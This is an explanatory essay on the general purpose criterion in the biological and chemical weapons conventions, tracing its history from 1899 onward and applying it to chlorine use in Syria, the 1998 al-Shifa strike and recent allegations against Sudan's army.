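# The general purpose criterion in chemical and biological weapons treaties

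## What do the two treaties ban, and how do they define a weapon?

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1993. The BWC came into force in 1975 and the CWC in 1997. Each bars its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping the weapons it covers. Both treaties define these weapons by starting with a very broad class (biological agents and toxins in the BWC, toxic chemicals in the CWC) and exempting whatever people hold for an acceptable purpose, in a kind and amount that suits that purpose. Neither treaty defines them by a list of forbidden substances.

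Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, any agent that can cause harm is a banned weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The phrase comes from commentators and appears in neither treaty.

### Members and inspectors

Nearly every country is a state party to both treaties, and so is bound by them. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office, lists 189 states parties to the BWC and four signatories that have yet to ratify it. The latest to join were Comoros and Kiribati in 2025, and CBW Events, a service that reports on the Geneva disarmament talks, counted eight states still outside the treaty afterward. The CWC has 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither, according to the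 Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington.

Only the CWC has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the treaty set up. Governments declare the plants that make, process or consume certain listed chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit to check that the declarations are complete and accurate. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these routine visits as cooperative rather than investigative. A state party that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in that state, declared or not, which the suspected state may not refuse. Members must also make the treaty's prohibitions a crime at home, so that a national court can try a person or a company as well as hold the state to its commitments.

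The BWC has almost none of this. It has fifteen articles, and Tuzmukhamedov's 2021 note for the UN's legal library, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, remarks that the whole treaty is barely half as long as the one CWC article that creates the OPCW. A BWC member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, which may then investigate. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added verification, but the talks stopped in 2001. A working group is now trying to agree on ways to strengthen the treaty, and its next session opens in Geneva on 7 December 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) grants that people often call the BWC weak because it lacks institutions and formal verification, but gives it a major part of the credit for biological weapons never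 becoming widespread. If that is right, the credit belongs mostly to the ban itself and to governments' willingness to honour it, since there were no inspectors.

### The dual-use problem

The drafters could not simply name the poisons, because some are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and weapons uses. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, yet world output exceeds 55 million tonnes a year, according to *What is a chemical weapon?* (2018), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench. Nitrogen mustard, which the OPCW lists among the blister agents, is also one of the oldest cancer drugs. The two uses overlap at least as closely in biology, because a laboratory often has to grow a germ to develop a vaccine against it.

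A ban by list works poorly for chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. Listing chlorine would ban an enormous legitimate industry, while leaving it off would allow anyone to fill a bomb with it. A list also covers only the chemicals its drafters knew about, so it would not ban a newly invented poison. The CWC's lists, known as the Schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors may check, but they do not limit the ban to those chemicals. Pearson argues in *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion* (2006) that the criterion extends the ban to every toxic chemical.

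Another approach is to ban use but not possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. Dual-use substances cause little trouble under such a rule, because a gas attack is seldom mistaken for a peaceful use such as water treatment, but a state breaches the rule only when it uses the weapon. The BWC's list of forbidden acts has the opposite gap, since it covers making and keeping biological weapons but does not mention using them. Review conferences, where members assess the treaty every five years, have closed that gap by interpreting the treaty to ban use as well. According to the ICRC, the Red Cross body concerned with the laws of war, their reasoning is that nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it.

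### The definition, step by step

Article I of the BWC commits each member "never in any circumstances" to make or hold "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins" if they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification" under a short list of acceptable uses. The ban also covers hardware, discussed below. Article II(1) of the CWC counts every toxic chemical, and every precursor of one, as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. The exception holds only while "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

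Both treaties define a weapon in three steps. They cover substances based on what the substances can do, exempt some based on their purpose, and set a check on that exemption. Much confusion about the criterion comes from mixing up the first two steps.

The CWC first defines a very broad set of chemicals. Under Article II(2), a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm humans or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". The definition requires no intent to cause harm and sets no minimum potency, and it covers chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". The treaty also covers precursors, which are reactants that take part at any stage in making a toxic chemical. This first step therefore includes a drum of chlorine at a swimming pool and many of the contents of a hospital pharmacy.

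The CWC defines toxic chemicals by their harm to humans or animals, so a herbicide that kills only crops is not a toxic chemical under the treaty. The preamble does, however, recognise a ban on using herbicides as a method of warfare. According to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a herbicide deliberately used against people or animals could also count as a chemical weapon.

The BWC initially captures even more than the CWC. Article I covers biological agents, and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", without any test of harmfulness. Toxins are poisons that living things produce. They cannot multiply, and chemists can synthesise many of them, which is why that phrase is useful and why both treaties cover toxins. Read literally, though, Article I also covers baker's yeast. Tuzmukhamedov notes that the treaty offers no comprehensive definition and suggests that the negotiating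 record can help to fill the gap, including a 1970 World Health Organization report that referred to agents meant for use in war against people, animals or plants. The gap matters little in practice, because the next step, the purpose test, excludes yeast kept for baking.

Release turns on purpose. Article II(9) of the CWC recognises four kinds of permitted purpose:

- peaceful purposes, among them industry, agriculture, research, medicine and pharmacy;
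- protective purposes, if they relate directly to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as the testing of gas masks;
- military purposes that involve no chemical weapons and do not rely on a chemical's toxicity as a way of fighting, which leaves room for a rocket fuel that happens to be poisonous;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The BWC permits biological agents for three kinds of purpose, which are prophylactic, protective and "other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means intended to prevent disease. On Tuzmukhamedov's reading, the first two together may cover vaccines, antidotes, methods of treatment, protective clothing and filtration systems, along with the research behind them. The treaty does not define "peaceful". Unlike the CWC, it has no separate categories for military purposes and law enforcement, so an army or police force must justify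 holding a biological agent under one of these three purposes.

Neither treaty tries to list forbidden purposes. The CWC lists the purposes it permits and prohibits all others, and the OPCW observes that it never spells out what a chemical weapons purpose would be. The Trench describes prohibition as the default. A poisoning by terrorists, or the murder of an exile by a foreign intelligence service, is not warfare in any ordinary sense, but the poison is still a chemical weapon because murder is not among the four permitted purposes. A definition based on "use in war" would have left room to argue that such cases were not covered.

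The last of the three steps, the types-and-quantities test, exists because people can lie about why they hold a substance. The type and quantity are easier to check than the owner's intentions, and they must fit the stated purpose. A laboratory that says it is calibrating gas detectors has a reason to hold a very small sample of a nerve agent, but not tonnes of it. The OPCW calls this requirement the "Principle of Consistency". In the CWC it is an extra condition, so a stock far too large for its peaceful purpose is banned even if the owner's intention is sincere. Neither definition gives a figure, so someone has to judge how much is too much in each case.

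The BWC combines the exception for permitted purposes and the condition on types and quantities in a single phrase, which is why Tuzmukhamedov speaks of a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. The CWC's exception depends on what a chemical is "intended" for, while the BWC's depends on whether the holding has a "justification". The CWC's wording seems to concern the holder's state of mind, whereas the BWC's seems to concern whether the reasons for the holding are sound. The CWC's added condition on types and quantities considerably narrows this difference, because it also requires the stock itself to be consistent with the stated intention.

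The criterion is not limited to particular substances, weapons programmes or classes of owner. It applies equally to a defence ministry's stock and a paint company's, and it will also apply to a compound first made next year. Only purpose can exempt a substance from the ban. Two identical drums of a chemical can differ in legal status because their owners plan to use them differently, and a drum's status can change if its owner decides to put it to another use.

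### Munitions and equipment

The treaties use a different test for hardware. Under the CWC, a munition or device is a chemical weapon if it is "specifically designed" to kill or injure by releasing a toxic chemical, and equipment is a chemical weapon if it is made specifically for direct use with such munitions. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's National Authority (the office each member has to carry out the CWC at home), explains that this wording refers to the intent behind making the item.

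A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, whereas a steel canister counts as one only if it is designed to cause harm with poison. No minimum quantity applies to such devices, so a single shell can qualify as a weapon.

The purpose test also applies to munitions, because the munitions clause covers only devices for the toxic chemicals "specified in subparagraph (a)", which excludes chemicals intended for permitted purposes. A tear-gas grenade in a police store is built to spread a toxic chemical. But riot control is a permitted purpose, so neither the gas nor the grenade is a chemical weapon, as long as the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. If an army holds the same grenade to use against enemy troops, both the gas and the grenade are chemical weapons.

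It is less clear whether ordinary equipment counts as a weapon when someone misuses it. The OPCW's list of examples includes civilian items "when used or intended for chemical weapons use". For a chemical, that follows directly from the treaty. For a crop sprayer, it is harder to reconcile with the text, because the manufacturer designed the sprayer for crops and the words "specifically designed" do not obviously cover it. The poison in the tank would certainly be a chemical weapon, which is normally enough to establish a breach.

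The BWC's hardware clause is shorter than the CWC's. It covers "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" that are "designed" to use the banned agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", whereas the CWC says "specifically designed". Tuzmukhamedov reads "hostile purposes" as extending the clause beyond wars between states to civil wars and to internal unrest that falls short of war.

Under the CWC, the parts of a chemical weapon count as chemical weapons "together or separately". EUNPDC, a European network that runs arms control courses, teaches that the agent, the means of delivery and the specialised equipment are each a chemical weapon. For example, a government that keeps empty gas shells in one depot and the filling for them in another has chemical weapons in both.

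## Where did the criterion come from, and what was tried before it?

Governments tried several times to ban poison weapons before the BWC, but they usually had trouble defining them. The Hague Declaration of 1899 prohibited projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which were not projectiles. After the war, the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make, import or possess chemical weapons. In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders (2025) calls Articles 171 and 172 of the treaty a forerunner of the definitions in the BWC and CWC, because they described a chemical weapon in three parts. The victors, however, kept their own gas programmes and were not bound by the ban.

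### Research, manufacture and trade

The Washington Naval Conference, which ran from November 1921 to February 1922, was the first serious attempt after the war to bind the victors too. France, Britain, Italy, Japan and the United States sent experts to a subcommittee on chemical warfare, and Zanders reprints its findings in a book chapter also called *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The experts held that nobody could prohibit, restrict or supervise research into new gases. They thought it impossible to restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, because several war gases already had large and growing peacetime uses. Some delegates suggested capping the quantities of certain gases, but the majority considered even that impracticable. The subcommittee also rejected limits based on the kind of gas or its effects on people. The remaining option was a rule that armies would not use gas against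 cities and other large groups of non-combatants, but could use it without limit against enemy forces.

The American delegation rejected this conclusion, although its own experts had favoured unrestricted use of gas, according to a contemporary account cited in The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, proposed banning all use of gas in war, and the five powers adopted the ban as Article V of a treaty on submarines and gas. France objected to the submarine clauses and refused to ratify, so the treaty never came into force. The Canadian delegate Robert Borden supported Article V but doubted that it would stop anyone from preparing in peacetime to make gas on a large scale.

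The next attempt came at a conference on the arms trade, which the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, opened in Geneva in May 1925. Theodore Burton, who led the American delegation, proposed a ban on exporting poisonous gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". This wording already contained a purpose test, but Burton conceded that someone would have to distinguish gases for war from gases for industry.

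The delegates tried to distinguish military from civilian chemicals by the chemicals themselves, but could not. Their rapporteur, the Italian general Alberto de Marinis, quoted a French professor, André Mayer, who saw very little difference between manufacturing medicines and manufacturing war gases. He also quoted Joaquin Zanetti, a chemist at Columbia University, who warned that chemical factories could switch to war production almost overnight. The French delegate Colonel Réquin thought that states might ban exports of certain gas-filled shells, but never of the chemicals. *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, gives these exchanges at length. Zanders (1996) points out in *The CWC in the Context of the 1925 Geneva Debates* that Burton's purpose test did not help, because an exporting government could not verify what the buyer would do with the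 cargo.

An export ban would also have been unfair, because countries with a chemical industry could still have made gas, while countries without one could no longer have bought it. Many delegates added that a trade ban was worth little while gas warfare itself remained lawful, and the conference's Legal Committee could not agree that international law forbade gas warfare. Burton therefore returned to the Washington text. The Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski persuaded the conference to include bacteriological warfare, and on 17 June 1925 the delegates signed the Geneva Protocol. It banned only use, so the delegates avoided the dual-use problem. Many governments then reserved the right to answer a gas attack with gas, which gave them a reason to keep stocks.

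### Defining poison by its effects

In 1932 the League's disarmament conference took up the problem again and asked a special committee of fourteen states whether chemical and bacteriological weapons belonged among the arms it might ban. The committee's answer, the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932), contains much of the first step of the modern definition.

The League's committee refused to list substances by chemical composition, because its definition had to cover poisons that nobody had discovered yet. It used "the physiological effects of the substances on living creatures" instead, and included every harmful substance, natural or synthetic, solid, liquid or gas. The Washington experts had rejected effects as a basis for limits ten years earlier, but they seem to have had in mind separating tolerable gases from intolerable ones, and effects are poorly suited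 to that. The committee used effects to define a single class that included all of the gases.

For the same reason, the committee set no minimum level of harm. Exempting the milder gases would have weakened the ban. Soldiers under attack would also have had trouble identifying the gas, so a state might have made a false accusation in good faith. Ranking gases by harmfulness would have been slow, and the ranking would have needed constant updating. One delegation defended police use of tear gas, and the committee accepted the point but did not change the rule for war. The committee included substances harmful to animals but did not specifically mention plants, because it assumed that any chemical used against crops would in practice also hurt people or animals. Later herbicides made that assumption look doubtful.

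The committee then listed what it wanted to exclude from the ban. Carbon monoxide and other toxic fumes from explosives did not count unless the explosive was designed or used to produce them. Smoke screens did not count if the smoke was harmless in normal use. Disinfectants, medicines and pest control for armies were also excluded because they were not meant to injure an enemy.

In his slides *A Century of Chemical Weapons*, Zanders (2015) traces the foundations of the general purpose criterion to this report. That is fair for the definition of a toxic chemical, but the report treated purpose quite differently from the later treaties. A chemical came under the ban only when someone used it "for the purpose of injuring an adversary", whereas the later treaties make the ban the default. The committee's exceptions mostly covered by-products and smoke, and did not set out reasons for owning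 a poison. The Soviet delegation complained that the exercise merely restated the Geneva Protocol with a few extra details, and that the important thing was to ban preparations in peacetime.

### Could a ban reach preparations?

The conference asked the committee that question in November. The League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932) was discouraging, and it raised objections that critics of a purpose-based ban could still use.

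The experts first considered banning only the few substances, such as mustard gas, that had no use except in war. But any list would need amending whenever chemists discovered a new poison or someone found a peaceful use for a listed one, and an industrial country could improvise the banned substances from ordinary ones anyway. They ruled out a ban on dual-use chemicals because it would either have no effect or do "irreparable damage" to the chemical industry. They even doubted that forbidding armies to hold such chemicals would help, because an army could requisition them from factories as soon as it wanted them.

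Another option was to leave manufacture, trade and stocks free and prohibit only the intention to use them for chemical warfare. The committee considered what evidence might reveal such an intention. Government involvement in a chemical plant proved little, since a state might simply want fertiliser or dyes. Unusually large stocks also proved little, because fashions in dyestuffs changed, pests appeared without warning, and manufacturers often misjudged demand. Any limit that allowed for all this would be too loose to prevent preparations for war. An abnormal stock might count as an indication alongside other facts, but the intention was "not susceptible of proof". The experts said that hospitals and laboratories everywhere held virulent bacteria, and that in practice nobody could prevent preparations for bacteriological warfare.

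Three months later Britain proposed a ban that depended partly on intention. Article 52 of the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933) prohibited all preparations for chemical, incendiary and bacterial warfare, in peacetime as well as in war. Article 53, which Zanders cites as Article 52, turned this into specific prohibitions and treated two classes of goods differently:

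- Nobody could make, trade or possess substances and appliances "exclusively suited" to chemical or incendiary warfare. The draft excepted the quantities of chemicals needed for protective experiments, medical research and laboratory work. Governments had to authorise manufacture and report the amounts used in protective experiments.
- For goods with both peaceful and military uses, the draft prohibited manufacture, trade and possession only "with intent to use them" in breach of the ban on chemical warfare.

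The rule for war-only substances closely resembles the general purpose criterion, since it starts from a ban and then allows limited quantities for named purposes. Dual-use goods, by contrast, remain lawful until someone shows a hostile intention. Under that draft, an accuser would have had to prove what the owner of a tank of chlorine meant to do with it, which the League's experts had just called impossible. The later treaties in effect extended the stricter rule to every toxic chemical, including chlorine.

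The draft had other gaps. Article 53 banned training troops to use bacteria but did not cover possessing bacteria. Article 47 allowed the victim of a chemical attack to retaliate in kind, on conditions that governments would agree later. The League's experts had warned that such a right would tempt countries to prepare in advance. Article 88, however, would have kept the articles on chemical warfare in force even when a government suspended much of the convention in wartime or because it saw a threat to its security. The disarmament conference petered out in 1934 without adopting a treaty.

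### West Germany and the biological treaty

A version of the idea became binding law in Western Europe in the 1950s. When West Germany joined the Western alliance, it promised not to manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and a protocol to the Brussels Treaty recorded the promise. The *Paris Agreements* of October 1954 defined a chemical weapon as equipment "expressly designed" to use the toxic or other damaging properties of a chemical for military purposes. The definition also covered every chemical with such properties that the equipment could use, but excluded quantities that did not exceed "peaceful civilian requirements". The definition of biological weapons followed the same pattern and mentioned harmful insects by name.

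This definition was closer to the modern criterion than the British draft. It had no separate rule for dual-use chemicals and did not require proof of hostile intent. It covered substances based on what they could do, but exempted amounts suited to civilian needs. The agreements also created an agency that could inspect factories. But the ban on manufacture bound only West Germany. Other members could still produce these weapons, and once they did, the alliance's council would decide by majority vote how much they could keep on the European mainland.

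In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Its draft convention of July 1969 banned biological warfare and the production of agents of types and in quantities without a peaceful justification. The United States renounced biological weapons that November, after congressional hearings, a presidential policy review and what SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, described as a rising tide of public concern. The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty for both kinds of weapon but agreed to separate them in March 1971. That August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts, which kept the British approach to types and quantities but left out the ban on use because the Geneva Protocol already banned it. Governments approved the final text within months.

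The experts of 1932 had said that nobody could prevent preparations for biological warfare, and the BWC, which had no inspectors, did not really solve this problem. Governments could accept this partly because their armed forces saw little value in biological weapons. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that military planners thought the weapons' effects on a battlefield were too unpredictable. Armies had repeatedly used chemical weapons, however, and the United States and Britain in particular would not accept such a simple treaty for them.

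### Purpose or potency?

The chemical negotiations therefore reopened the question of definition. In the United Nations working paper *Proposed definition of a chemical warfare agent and chemical munitions* (CD/94, April 1980), Belgium argued for more precision. It found the general purpose criterion useful for separating poisons used as weapons from other military chemicals, such as rocket fuel, but thought that no single criterion was sufficient. It wanted the treaty to add measures of toxicity, descriptions of chemical families by structure, and a list of named chemicals that could be extended. A chemical warfare agent would then be defined as a chemical used for its "duly defined toxic properties".

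The approach was attractive because inspectors can measure toxicity or identify a molecule, but they cannot measure a purpose. But the paper also shows that drawing the line would have been hard. A threshold based on lethal doses would miss chemicals that disable people without killing them, so the Belgians wanted further criteria for physical and mental incapacitation. They admitted that the boundaries between lethal, incapacitating and irritant agents were fluid, because a small dose of nerve gas may only incapacitate. Binary weapons were also a problem because their components become highly toxic only when combined, so testing each component could miss the weapon.

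Belgium also brought back the distinction between war-only and dual-use chemicals. It would have allowed only minimal amounts of war-only chemicals for protection and research, and put its own needs at a few hundred milligrams of each a year. A state would violate the treaty if it held more dual-use chemicals than its lawful uses required and could not give a satisfactory economic explanation. This improved on the British draft because an unexplained surplus would count as a breach without separate proof of intent. The Belgians still expected endless arguments over unusual stocks, and wanted governments to declare such stocks and place them under surveillance.

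The negotiators kept most of these tools but used them differently. Bernauer's account shows that by the end of 1989 their working draft already had three schedules of chemicals, with separate rules for declaration and inspection. The text completed in 1992 defined a chemical weapon by purpose, types and quantities, with no toxicity threshold. Toxicity and chemical structure help to determine which substances go on the schedules. The definition still requires the judgement about purpose that Belgium had hoped to make more exact.

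### Did a ban on use have to come first?

Zanders concludes from this history that a ban on use is "the precondition" for the criterion to work. In his post for Arms Control Law, he writes that the negotiators of 1925 understood that no other activity connected with the weapons "could legally be curtailed" without a global ban on use.

The debates of 1925 give him considerable support. General de Marinis ranked a ban on chemical warfare well above a ban on trade, and the British delegate Colonel Lowe observed that stopping exports would not prevent use. The order also makes logical sense, because a purpose test works only if the law prohibits at least one purpose. If armies may lawfully fight with gas, then "for use in war" is an acceptable reason to make it, and the test excludes nothing. The British draft relied on this connection when it defined the forbidden intention as an intention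 to break its own ban on use.

The claim is too strong as a statement about what law can do, though, because states can agree to give up making a weapon without first agreeing never to use it. West Germany's 1954 promise concerned manufacture, and the definitions attached to it did not depend on a ban on use. A treaty can also reject the hostile purpose and prohibit possession at the same time, as the CWC does. The precondition is better described as a rule against the hostile purpose, which either a ban on use or a ban on possession can supply. Zanders came closer to this in 1996, when he argued that the CWC's workability depended on a global ban covering both chemical weapons and preparations for their use.

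Banning use did not solve the problem either. The Geneva Protocol had been in force for almost five years when the League's experts concluded in December 1932 that a ban on preparations would have little practical effect. Part of the difficulty was that some governments had reserved the right to retaliate, so they could say they were making gas for that lawful purpose. The BWC and CWC removed this excuse by binding each member in all circumstances.

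## How do you decide whether a particular substance is a weapon?

An official applying the CWC's three-step definition to a particular stock can usually check in a reference book whether the substance can cause harm. Purpose is much harder to determine, because the official has to infer it from evidence such as containers, equipment, paperwork and who controls the stock.

Nearly every country needs chlorine, but armies have used it as a weapon in both this century and the last.

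### Chlorine at a waterworks

Suppose an inspector visits the waterworks of a mid-sized town and finds nine tonnes of chlorine in pressurised cylinders. Chlorine gas damages the lungs and can kill, so it is a toxic chemical under the treaty. Pearson reports that a task force from the United States, Britain and Canada listed it among 21 high-hazard industrial chemicals in 1998, but a much milder poison would also meet the treaty's definition. So far, the inspector has established only that the chlorine must have a lawful purpose.

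The manager says that the chlorine is for disinfecting drinking water, which is a peaceful purpose. The inspector can easily check this, since the site has treatment tanks, dosing equipment and pipes leading to the town. The inspector then compares the stock with the need. If the works treats 50,000 cubic metres of water a day and adds two grams of chlorine to each, it uses 100 kilograms a day, and nine tonnes will last three months, which is a sensible reserve where deliveries are unreliable. Ninety tonnes would last about two and a half years, and the manager would need to explain why the site holds so much. The type of chemical also matters, because a waterworks that disinfects only with liquid bleach has no obvious use for cylinders of chlorine gas.

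The chlorine passes this test, so it is lawful. If an army officer then tells the manager to set aside one cylinder for the air force to drop on a rebel-held town, that chlorine is already a chemical weapon under the treaty's wording, because the people who control it now intend to poison someone with it. This is true even though the gas has not changed and the cylinder may stay in the same rack for weeks. When technicians build the cylinder into a barrel bomb, an improvised munition that a helicopter crew can push out of the cargo door, the bomb also becomes a chemical weapon because they designed it to release poison.

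The types-and-quantities test would not have caught this. A cylinder the size of the ones the OPCW later recovered in Syria would last this imaginary waterworks less than two days, and its loss could easily pass for a bookkeeping error. Comparing stocks with needs is a good way to expose a large programme, but usually only evidence of intent will reveal a small diversion.

### Evidence of intent

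The League of Nations' experts thought in 1932 that nobody could prove an intention to use a substance as a weapon. They were too pessimistic, at least about plans past the early stages, because people preparing a gas attack have to do things that a waterworks never does.

Packaging can help show whether a substance is a weapon. Chlorine is ordinarily kept in pressurised cylinders, so a cylinder alone is not evidence of a weapon, though alterations to it may be strong evidence, particularly if they make it less safe to store and easier to break open. Delivery devices are even stronger evidence. Their absence is only weak evidence of innocence, because attackers have used chemicals without anything that resembles a munition. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, for example, used lorries in suicide attacks in 2006 and 2007 (Zanders 2025, *Chemical Weapons*).

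The choice of chemical can also suggest its intended purpose. According to Zanders, armies have used or stockpiled only about 70 of the millions of toxic chemicals since the First World War. A useful warfare agent has to be easy to make, keep well in storage and survive its release, and few poisons meet all three requirements. Screening poisons for these qualities therefore suggests weapons work, though researchers who design gas masks may also need to know which poisons an enemy would pick.

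Purchase orders, test reports and military orders can link a stock to a purpose. The identity of the users is also evidence, since a helicopter squadron would not be using a chemical to treat a town's drinking water. But an army may treat water at its own bases, and a clerk can falsify a purchase order. Most single pieces of evidence have an innocent explanation, so an inspector needs several independent ones.

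### Chlorine attacks in Syria

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, during its civil war, and chlorine attacks continued afterward. An OPCW fact-finding mission examined whether attackers had used chemicals as weapons. A separate OPCW team, which began work in 2019, tried to identify who was responsible. It has blamed Syrian government forces for chlorine attacks on four places:

- **Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016.** A helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a hospital. The gas injured 35 people whom the investigators could name and affected dozens more, according to the report that the OPCW (2026) published in January.
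- **Ltamenah, 25 March 2017.** A cylinder broke through the roof of a hospital and released chlorine, affecting at least 30 people. Al-Bab (2020), a website on the Middle East, quotes the finding.
- **Saraqib, 4 February 2018.** Chlorine from at least one cylinder spread over a large area and affected at least 12 people, as Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021) recounts.
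- **Douma, 7 April 2018.** Two cylinders hit a housing block. Witnesses put the dead at 43, according to Shephard Media's *Syrian government rejects watchdog report on deadly chlorine attack*.

An earlier joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations had also found the government responsible for chlorine attacks at Talmenes on 21 April 2014 and at Sarmin and Qmenas on 16 March 2015.

The OPCW's Kafr Zeita investigation shows how inspectors judge whether an industrial object has become a weapon. Markings on the cylinder showed that a factory had made it in 2001 to hold chlorine, so it was originally lawful equipment. When it hit the ground, it lacked the cap that protects the valve from accidental damage, which the investigators took as a sign that someone had deliberately turned it into a weapon. They also found remains of fittings that would help it fall as a bomb and that serve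 no purpose in storing chemicals. The damage matched a fall from a great height, and corrosion showed that a corrosive gas had escaped from the top.

Other irritants also cause coughing and streaming eyes, so the team relied on victims' symptoms only in combination with the chemical analysis and survivors' descriptions of the smell. Altogether it reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples.

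The government of Bashar al-Assad denied using chemical weapons and argued that a gas attack in an open valley would have served no military purpose. The team therefore considered whether opponents had staged the scene. Its best argument against staging was that nobody had documented the bomb's design before that day, and Syrian forces later used it repeatedly. A forger would have copied a bomb that the army was already known to use, and could hardly have guessed which one it would adopt next.

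Syria's new authorities, who took over after Assad fled in December 2024, gave the team flight records from the airbase it had identified, but no matching flight appeared in them. Experts told the team that the air force might well have left a chemical mission out of its official log. That is plausible, but one would also expect no entry if the flight never took place, so the records don't support either side much. The attribution rests mainly on witnesses, including at least five aircraft spotters, and on the physical evidence. The team's standard was "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is lower than the proof a criminal court would require.

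The dispute was over what had happened and who had done it, not really over the criterion. Nobody argued that chlorine falls outside the treaty because waterworks use it, and dropping the gas on a town serves no purpose that the treaty permits. Purpose is much harder to establish before anyone has used the chemical.

### The al-Shifa factory

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, killing at least one person. Two weeks earlier al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. American officials said the factory had links to Osama bin Laden and was involved in making VX, a nerve agent. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had secretly collected near the plant. They said it contained a trace of EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make VX.

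If the analysis was right, a chemical within the CWC's broad first category had been in the soil, but the sample did not show how it got there or why anyone had it. A trace in the ground also gives almost no idea of how much the factory held. The officials inferred the purpose from the chemical's presence, arguing that EMPTA had no commercial use. Chemists soon pointed to possible civilian uses, though not to any large ones. Some also suggested that the laboratory might have mistaken the residue of a similar pesticide for EMPTA.

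The factory was one of Sudan's main producers of medicines, which American officials had not acknowledged at first. It could still have been making weapons ingredients in secret, but its medical work made innocent explanations more likely and should have raised the amount of evidence needed to conclude otherwise. Thomas Tullius, a Boston University chemist working for the owner's lawyers, reported in 1999 that samples from the ruins contained no EMPTA. Because the samples were taken after the strike, they could not prove that the original result was wrong. The United States released the owner's frozen assets that year but did not concede a mistake, and some officials involved continued to defend the strike.

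Sudan had not yet joined the CWC, so the United States could not have demanded a challenge inspection. Sudan asked the UN Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request. Nobody outside the American government could retest the original soil. In the Kafr Zeita case, by contrast, the OPCW kept the cylinder for years, sent samples to more than one laboratory and had outside experts examine the cylinder.

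### Sudan's own chlorine

Sudan joined the treaty in 1999, and its army is now accused of using chlorine. The broadcaster France 24 reported that aircraft dropped barrels of the gas in September 2024 on a military base and an oil refinery north of Khartoum. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army, held both sites. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan’s Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) independently confirmed the videos' locations and called for a challenge inspection.

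*Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (Kimball, 2026) describes how reporters traced the chlorine to an Indian exporter. The Sudanese importer had assured the company that it was "only to treat potable water". Some 17 million people in Sudan lack safe drinking water, so the exporter had good reason to believe this, and it may have been true at the time. A later holder can change the purpose of a shipment without the seller or the importer knowing.

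Newspapers published more evidence in September 2026. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that documents obtained by The Washington Post described a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and two sites for making and testing them. *Sudan Military Faces Scrutiny Over Chlorine Bombs* (2026) summarises a New York Times dossier suggesting that some of the chlorine came from a civilian water treatment plant and that officials tried to erase the evidence. If the documents are genuine, they are far better evidence of purpose than the soil at al-Shifa, because water treatment requires neither weapons tests nor filled munitions. But the Post got its material from Middle Eastern security officials, and the experts it consulted said that only site visits could settle the matter.

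A team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi and found their accounts credible and consistent with exposure to toxic chemicals. But the team could not firmly identify the substance or conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon. Sudan denies the allegations. Its delegation told the CWC's annual conference in November that a national committee had begun to check them, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026).

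### "Intended" and "no justification"

The BWC's test works in much the same way for most stocks. A laboratory that tests anthrax vaccines needs live bacteria to find out whether vaccinated animals survive infection. It could easily justify keeping a few vials for scheduled experiments, but not a stock thousands of times larger than those experiments could use. Keeping that much would breach the treaty even if the laboratory's director sincerely believed it might be useful. A vaccine manufacturer could justify growing far more bacteria than a testing laboratory, but would normally use a weakened strain, so an inspector would want to know both the strain and the quantity. An oversized stock of a toxic chemical would likewise fail the CWC's separate check on types and quantities.

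The wording matters more when the stock is small and the intention is hostile. If a researcher kept two vials of a toxic chemical to poison a rival, they would plainly be a chemical weapon, because that purpose is not permitted. If the vials held a dangerous bacterium instead, the BWC's text would be less direct, because it ties the justification to types and quantities, and a vaccine laboratory could justify having two vials. On a very literal reading, the researcher could argue that the BWC allows them.

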